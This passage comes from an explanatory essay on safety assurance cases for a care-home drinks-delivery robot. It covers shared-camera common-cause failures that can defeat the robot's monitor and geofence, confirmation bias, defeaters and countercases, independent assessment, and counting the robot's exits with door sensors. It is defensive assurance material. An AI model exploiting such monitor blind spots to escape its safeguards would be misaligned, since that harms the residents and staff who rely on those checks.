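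The remedy is to separate the safeguards. A laser scanner could enforce the boundary and a bumper switch could stop the robot on contact, both without using the camera. The robot could also check its lens against a printed pattern at the charging dock before each trip, although this would miss fog that forms later. Auditors should cover the camera lens while the robot is moving towards a person and towards the boundary, because testing the policy, the geofence and the monitor separately, each with a clean lens, would not reveal the problem.

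Under SACE, engineers should look for common causes of failure throughout development. Separate pieces of evidence can also be flawed for the same reason. If the developers test the policy and calibrate the monitor in the same 20 rooms, neither set of results covers kinds of room not found among those 20. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering such dependence.

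### Confirmation bias and the search for objections

A team that has spent years building a robot will find it easier to notice evidence that the robot is safe than evidence that it isn't. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for more rigorous safety arguments, calls this confirmation bias a natural concern, because the team's task is to build a case in support of the system. The problem is worse when the safety argument is written last, because a serious objection would then delay the release. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), developers have often written the argument as a final step, and they sometimes use its notation to document decisions they have already made. *Safety cases for frontier AI* reports the criticism that such arguments create a false sense of assurance because they are very hard to write adequately or review properly.

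Outside reviewers are one answer. *Assurance 2.0* considers competent reviewers a good defence but observes that they mostly arrive towards the end. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a principal contributor to the standard, UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but that assessor can work for the company being assessed and mainly checks that the argument is complete and traceable. This check could confirm that every claim about the drinks robot has evidence but miss that three of the claims depend on the same camera. The company also doesn't have to publish the argument, so a care home should make access to it a condition of purchase.

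*Assurance 2.0* proposes searching for objections, which it calls defeaters, from the start. It also suggests writing a countercase, an argument for the opposite of the main claim. For the care home, the countercase would be that more than 2 deliveries in 1,000 will fail. Its writer would have a reason to look for fogged lenses, night staff who switch off the geofence, and visitors who swap a resident's drink. Under the approach in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the argument is incomplete until the team has dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Accepted doubts that affect daily use belong in the instructions for staff.

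Many weak arguments follow familiar patterns, so reviewers can learn to recognise them. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) gives the example of calling a small drone safe because its last 100 flights went well. A hundred clean flights are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) offers a standard form for recording and managing objections, and reports that it exposed hidden assumptions in two case studies. It is unclear whether such forms make products safer, and a team could fill them with objections it already knows how to answer. A separate team with its own hidden tests, like the one in the delivery-vehicle study, has less reason to choose easy objections.

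Automation can also limit selective reporting. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) turn structured requirements into formal checks and automatically feed the results into the safety argument. For the drinks robot, the method could check the program that controls an emergency stop, but it would not prove that the learned policy recognises a thickened drink.

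Data collected in service provide a test that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to find fault. If q is 0.001, the robot can be expected to leave its domain about 1.4 times a week. Six or more exits in a week should trigger a review, because that would happen by chance in about one week in 300. The count has to come from something other than the robot's camera, such as door sensors, because a robot with a fogged lens may record no exits.
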